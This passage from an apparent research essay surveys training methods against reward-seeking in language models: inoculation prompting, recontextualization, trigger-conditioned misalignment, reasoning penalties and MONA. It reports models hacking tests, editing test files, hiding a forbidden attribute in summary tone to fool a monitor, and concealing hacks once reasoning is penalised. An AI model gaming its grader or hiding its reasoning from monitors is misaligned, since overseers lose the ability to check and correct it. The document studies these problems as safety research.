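The model's response also depends on how it values reward. Suppose reporting the security hole would raise the monitor's current score by 0.5, and the monitor thinks there is a 1% chance that the other side will win and deliver the promised reward. That reward would have to be worth more than 50 to outweigh the lost 0.5. If the monitor cares about only a single score between 0 and 1, no promised reward can be that large. A monitor that wants as much reward as possible could still accept the offer, and so could one that thinks the other side will probably win. Remote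 promises therefore seem unlikely to sway a model that wants a good mark for its current task, at least while the developers seem likely to stay in control.

### What experiments have tested

There is little direct evidence on any of this. Redwood Research's questions for future research include how reward-seeking models respond to strong evidence that they aren't in training, and whether they think about who will have the power to reward them.

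*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests a related kind of promise. Models write a report on a technical failure and are told that a sponsor will fund a particular outcome if judges, who don't know about the sponsor, pick their report as the best. The paper describes a gap between the outcomes models prefer and how they behave when their work could bring those outcomes about. This somewhat supports the view that distant promises have little effect on models. However, the sponsor offers to fund something in the world, not to reward the model, so a reward-seeker could ignore this offer and still respond to a promise of reward.

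Telling a model that nobody will grade its work could also change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to reward. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that prompts designed to lower motivation reliably reduce models' effort and performance. If the charity's agent did worse after reading that nobody would look at its report, the cause might be the lack of reward, or the agent might be responding to a discouraging prompt as a person would. To distinguish these explanations, an experiment would need a comparison prompt that is equally discouraging but says somebody will grade the work.

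The model would also have to believe what it reads, and after thousands of artificial tasks it has good reason to doubt a claim that this one is real. Training on synthetic documents might work better. Researchers could use them to teach one copy of a model that its developer deletes all conversations from a certain product, and another copy that the developer grades those conversations, and then give both copies the charity's twelve batches.

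## Which changes to training keep reward from becoming the goal?

For reward to become a model's goal, thoughts about the grader have to occur during training, go along with higher scores, and start to guide what the model does elsewhere. Developers can try to prevent any of these steps. Fixing a grader's blind spots removes much of the score advantage of thinking about the grader, but some blind spots always remain, so researchers have also looked for changes that help while the model can still cheat.

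### Asking for the cheat

In the median example with the mistaken test, training favours a model that follows the test over one that follows the user. If the developer adds a line to the training prompt that says to pass the tests even if they are wrong, an obedient model also follows the test, so it gets the same reward as a reward-seeking model.

This is one way to understand inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour and the developer removes that request before deployment. The method should keep a model that is rewarded for cheating during training from developing a general tendency to cheat.

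Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small model, Qwen-2-7B, to imitate solutions to Python problems. Each solution hard-coded the answer to the one test shown in the prompt. In some runs, the prompt also told the model to write code that works only on that test. The researchers then removed this instruction and tested the models on new problems, each with two hidden tests. The models trained with the instruction hacked less and solved more problems than a model trained on the same solutions without it. With two of the four instructions tried, they also did better than the original model. Instructions unrelated to hacking worked much less well.

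A second paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), suggests why this works. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish, in capital letters. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often still in capitals. The researchers think the instruction made the Spanish less surprising, so training put less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

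The earlier formula for imitation, in which the average push on a behaviour is $q-p$, fits this account. If every example is a hack and the model hacks 5% of the time, the push is 0.95. If an instruction already makes the model hack 80% of the time, the push is only 0.20.

On this account, the instructions that elicit the most hacking before training should protect best against learning it. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between elicited hacking and protection in four of their five cases. The exception was Qwen-2-7B, which the instructions protected even though none of them made the original model hack. They can't have reduced the initial pressure to learn hacking in that case, so the model probably learned to hack only when given the instructions.

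The method also depends on wording. In an experiment on flattery, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. An instruction may also prevent only what it describes. Tan and colleagues used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training models on insecure code or reward hacks. This almost eliminated the wider misalignment, but the models still wrote insecure code or hacked their rewards. To prevent reward-seeking, the instruction might have to mention an interest in the grader, which neither paper tested.

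### Does it work in reinforcement learning?

Both papers used imitation. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own rollouts with the instruction in its prompt, so the instruction can make it hack sooner. The method succeeds only if the hacking, or the harm that comes with it, disappears when the developer removes the instruction.

Results with inoculation prompts vary widely. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models worked on arithmetic problems and could cheat by changing the test file. With an inoculation prompt, they cheated nearly 100% of the time in training, but hardly ever after the researchers removed the prompt. In the coding experiments of *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), inoculated models still hacked in 23% to 45% of cases, depending on the system prompt, though these results were very uncertain. Without any countermeasure, the rate was about 50%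 under the system prompt used in training.

Other experiments measured wider misbehaviour instead. *Conditional misalignment* reports that in Anthropic's study of reward hacking, telling the model that hacking was allowed cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. *Shallow Beliefs* reproduced this benefit with Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. The inoculated models learned to hack but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to hack. However, a replication by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit in the models it tested.

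None of these experiments measured reward-seeking. A model told "Your only goal is to pass the tests" practises working out what the tests require, either out of obedience or, perhaps, because it wants the score. To tell which, researchers could remove the instruction and give two copies of the model opposite beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3. If the model was only obeying, the copies' behaviour should differ no more than it would have before training.

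### Changing the prompt between the rollout and the update

In recontextualization, the model writes its rollouts under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and the training program then updates the model as though the prompt had permitted it. According to *Conditional misalignment*, this teaches a model to resist misbehaving even when its instructions allow it.

The earlier experiment with honest solutions did almost the reverse. It removed a prompt that had encouraged hacking, and hacking increased. Recontextualization should instead carry over the restraint that the discouraging prompt produced.

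How well this works should depend on the update rule. Suppose the model hacks in 1% of rollouts under the discouraging prompt but would hack in 40% under the permissive one. If the model is trained only to imitate its rollouts, the push on hacking is $0.01-0.40$, or −0.39, so hacking becomes rarer even if the grader never detects it.

Now suppose the update follows the plain policy gradient. Let $a$ be the share of hacks in the rollouts, $b$ the probability of hacking under the permissive prompt, and $g$ the reward gap in favour of hacking. A hack has an advantage of $(1-a)g$ and any other rollout has $-ag$. The average push on hacking under the permissive prompt is then

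$$a(1-b)(1-a)g+(1-a)(-b)(-ag)=a(1-a)g$$

This is still positive if hacks get more reward than other rollouts, but it is about nine times smaller when $a$ is 1% than when $a$ is 10%. Under these simple assumptions, recontextualization with mean-subtracted rewards delays hacking by keeping hacks rare in the rollouts, and the delay ends if the model starts to hack despite the discouraging prompt.

If rollouts already contain hacks, rewriting their prompts afterwards to say that hacking was fine is not enough. Anthropic tried this and then trained a model to imitate the edited rollouts. *Conditional misalignment* reports that the model still became misaligned, especially on agentic tasks.

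### Misbehaviour tied to a trigger

A model that misbehaves only when its prompt asks for it can pass ordinary safety tests and still misbehave on input that resembles that prompt. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers to questions in the same format as those 90 examples.

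The researchers then trained ten models with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Inoculation worked on seven of them, which called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of answers when tested without a system prompt. With the inoculation prompt restored, those seven did so almost every time. "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought the behaviour back in some of them, as did the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The models had apparently learned to respond to the prompt's form as well as its meaning.

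Diluting bad data with good data can have the same effect. The researchers trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat. It gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 25% of the time when they asked it to write its answers as Python strings, which resembled the coding examples.

These experiments all used imitation. Reinforcement learning may weaken such triggers, because the model learns from its own rollouts and those rollouts include reasoning. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to answer trivia questions wrongly under an inoculation prompt. The prompt later brought out wider misalignment in about 12% of answers when GPT-4.1 had written the training examples itself, and in 22% when another model had written them. When DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on another model's wrong answers together with the reasoning behind them, the misalignment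 rate under the inoculation prompt was 3%, compared with 18% in an earlier experiment without reasoning.

Anything that looks like a test is an obvious trigger for reward-seeking. Training with an inoculation prompt about passing tests could produce a model that ignores the grader in conversation but pursues its approval whenever a user's project contains unit tests. Much of the work people do with coding assistants involves such projects.

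Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tried to prevent users from triggering the unwanted behaviour. They added a new token to a model's vocabulary, taught it to stand for that behaviour, and used it as the whole inoculation prompt. They then deleted the token so that no user could type it. When a user requested the behaviour in English, Qwen3.6-27B trained on reward hacks with this method gave misaligned answers 1.6% of the time, compared with about 15% after inoculation in English. The method did not work for flattery or harassment, and an attacker with access to the weights could partly restore the bad advice that two of three models had learned. Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the behaviour without deleting it.

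### Changing what the model has read

Before reinforcement learning, developers could also change the text about AI systems that a model is trained on. This could make thoughts about reward rarer when reinforcement learning starts, or keep the model from concluding that its character is bad when it does hack the reward.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI behaviour. More synthetic documents about misaligned AIs made the models behave worse, while more documents about well-behaved AIs lowered their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. This suggests that descriptions of AIs in pretraining data can affect how a model behaves, but the scores measure misalignment in general, not reward-seeking.

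Changing what a model says about reward may not change what it learns from reward. Before reinforcement learning, *Shallow Beliefs* trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 generated documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, defended this view in debate and approved of its own hacks.

But when the model that had read the documents learned to hack, it became more misaligned than a model that had never read them. On a combined misalignment score from 0 to 1, its training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the other model's between 0.25 and 0.36. It also learned to hack sooner. The researchers suspect the documents strengthened the link between hacking and misalignment that they were meant to break.

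The same method did create a new link. After training on documents that described reward hackers as judging actions by their consequences, the model judged actions this way more often once it had learned to hack. The researchers conclude that a few hundred million tokens can add an association but may be too few to override one from pretraining, which uses hundreds of billions or trillions. This could explain why Tice and colleagues had more success by changing pretraining, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure. *Shallow Beliefs* also cites an OpenAI study in which the benefits of such documents disappeared in more realistic tests.

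If thoughts about reward raise the score, using different pretraining text to make them much rarer at the start would only delay their spread.

### Teaching a reward-seeker to behave

If a model still becomes a reward-seeker, developers can reward it for honesty and penalise it for deception. This should weaken the influence of the grader's wishes on the model's actions. But the model could also improve its score by learning what the grader wants.

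The promise experiment with o3 shows how easily this could happen, because the late checkpoint rarely broke its promise once it believed the grader rewarded honesty. If developers penalised broken promises in training, the model might come to value promises, or it might only learn that graders check promises in tasks like this one. That belief alone would prevent most of the broken promises, so most rollouts would score well and training would have little left to correct. The model could still break promises in a task where it expected nobody to check.

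Højmark and colleagues report some preliminary evidence for this from the 2025 study in which Schoen and colleagues stress-tested anti-scheming training. The training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training. This would be expected if awareness leads a model to learn what the graders check instead of how to behave. But a model may also notice its graders most when training tasks look artificial, and lessons from artificial tasks may carry over poorly whatever the model's motive.

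### Penalising the thoughts themselves

Since reward-seeking often appears in a model's written reasoning, a developer might lower the reward of any rollout that mentions the grader. But the penalty applies only to the words, so a model can avoid it by hacking without mentioning the grader. Suppose a pass earns a reward of 1, honest work passes 60% of the time, hacks always pass, and the penalty is 0.5. A hack that mentions the grader then earns 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 average for honest work that doesn't mention it. But a hack that doesn't mention the grader still earns 1, so training can still reinforce hacking.

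| What the model does | Mean reward without the penalty | Mean reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Writes about the grader, then hacks | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hacks without writing about the grader | 1 | 1 |

With the penalty, honest work earns more than hacks that the model announces, so the penalty may seem to work at first. But silent hacks still earn 0.4 more than honest work. If they start in 1% of rollouts and compete only with honest work, they reach half of rollouts after about 270 average updates. The model then still hacks but no longer reveals it. Baker and colleagues (2025) refer to this danger in the title of *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation*.

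The penalty might still weaken the motive. In the experiment with honest solutions, training on thoughts about tests made GPT-4o-mini hack more, so training against such thoughts could make a model hack less. But the reward for successful hacks still reinforces hacking.

An experiment in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model's visible text can appear to leave out a forbidden consideration that still determines its decision. Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.5 Flash had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the synthetic data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

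After ordinary reinforcement learning, the summaries almost never triggered the monitor, but the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its score dropped sharply. The model had hidden nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's debts as very low compared with her income, but wrote that an otherwise identical English teacher had very little money to spare.

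The penalty probably didn't cause the model to hide the information. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

### Approving each step

The summary's tone was worth learning only because it helped the later loan decision score well. Farquhar and colleagues' method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), stops crediting the summary for that later score. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with later rewards as well as its own. MONA credits the action at step $t$ with $r_t+h_t$, where $r_t$ is its own reward and $h_t$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer judges this without seeing the outcome. A model can still learn to plan,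 but training rewards only plans that look good to the overseer in advance.

With MONA, changing the nationality on a loan application no longer affected the model's score. In the earlier experiment where a model wrote its own tests and then the code, MONA led to lower scores in training, but the code did better on tests the model had not written.

A third experiment used a simple simulated agent that had to push a box into a hole. The agent earned 1 for each box and lost 0.01 for each step, and the episode ended when a camera detected a box going in. The agent could push in two boxes if it first used one to block the camera. If this took ten extra steps, the second box would add 1 and the steps would subtract 0.10, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours it. Under MONA, blocking the camera earns none of the later reward, and the agent didn't learn to do it.

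MONA depends on keeping real outcomes out of the overseer's judgement. In another version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model read each summary and made a decision, and the score for that decision was used as the approval. The model again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, because this now raised the approval.

Lindner, one of the researchers, discussed a subtler version of this problem in his interview with Filan. An overseer might approve a business plan because they correctly foresee that it will make money, without seeing that it will do so dishonestly. Lindner thinks this is unlikely when a person simply thinks a plan through, but accepts that a prediction market about outcomes could cause it.

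MONA also doesn't prevent cheats that fit in a single step. The model can still flatter the overseer, or write code that returns the expected answer for each test. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such cheats are easier to detect, and advise developers to choose steps small enough to evaluate accurately. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, because it stops a model from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognise.

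MONA rewards a model only for approval of its current action, which gives a reward-seeker less reason to set up future rewards. It doesn't stop a model from wanting approval, and it may not remove a longer-term goal that the model already has. A model with such a goal could earn full approval until it reached a step that the overseer misjudged.
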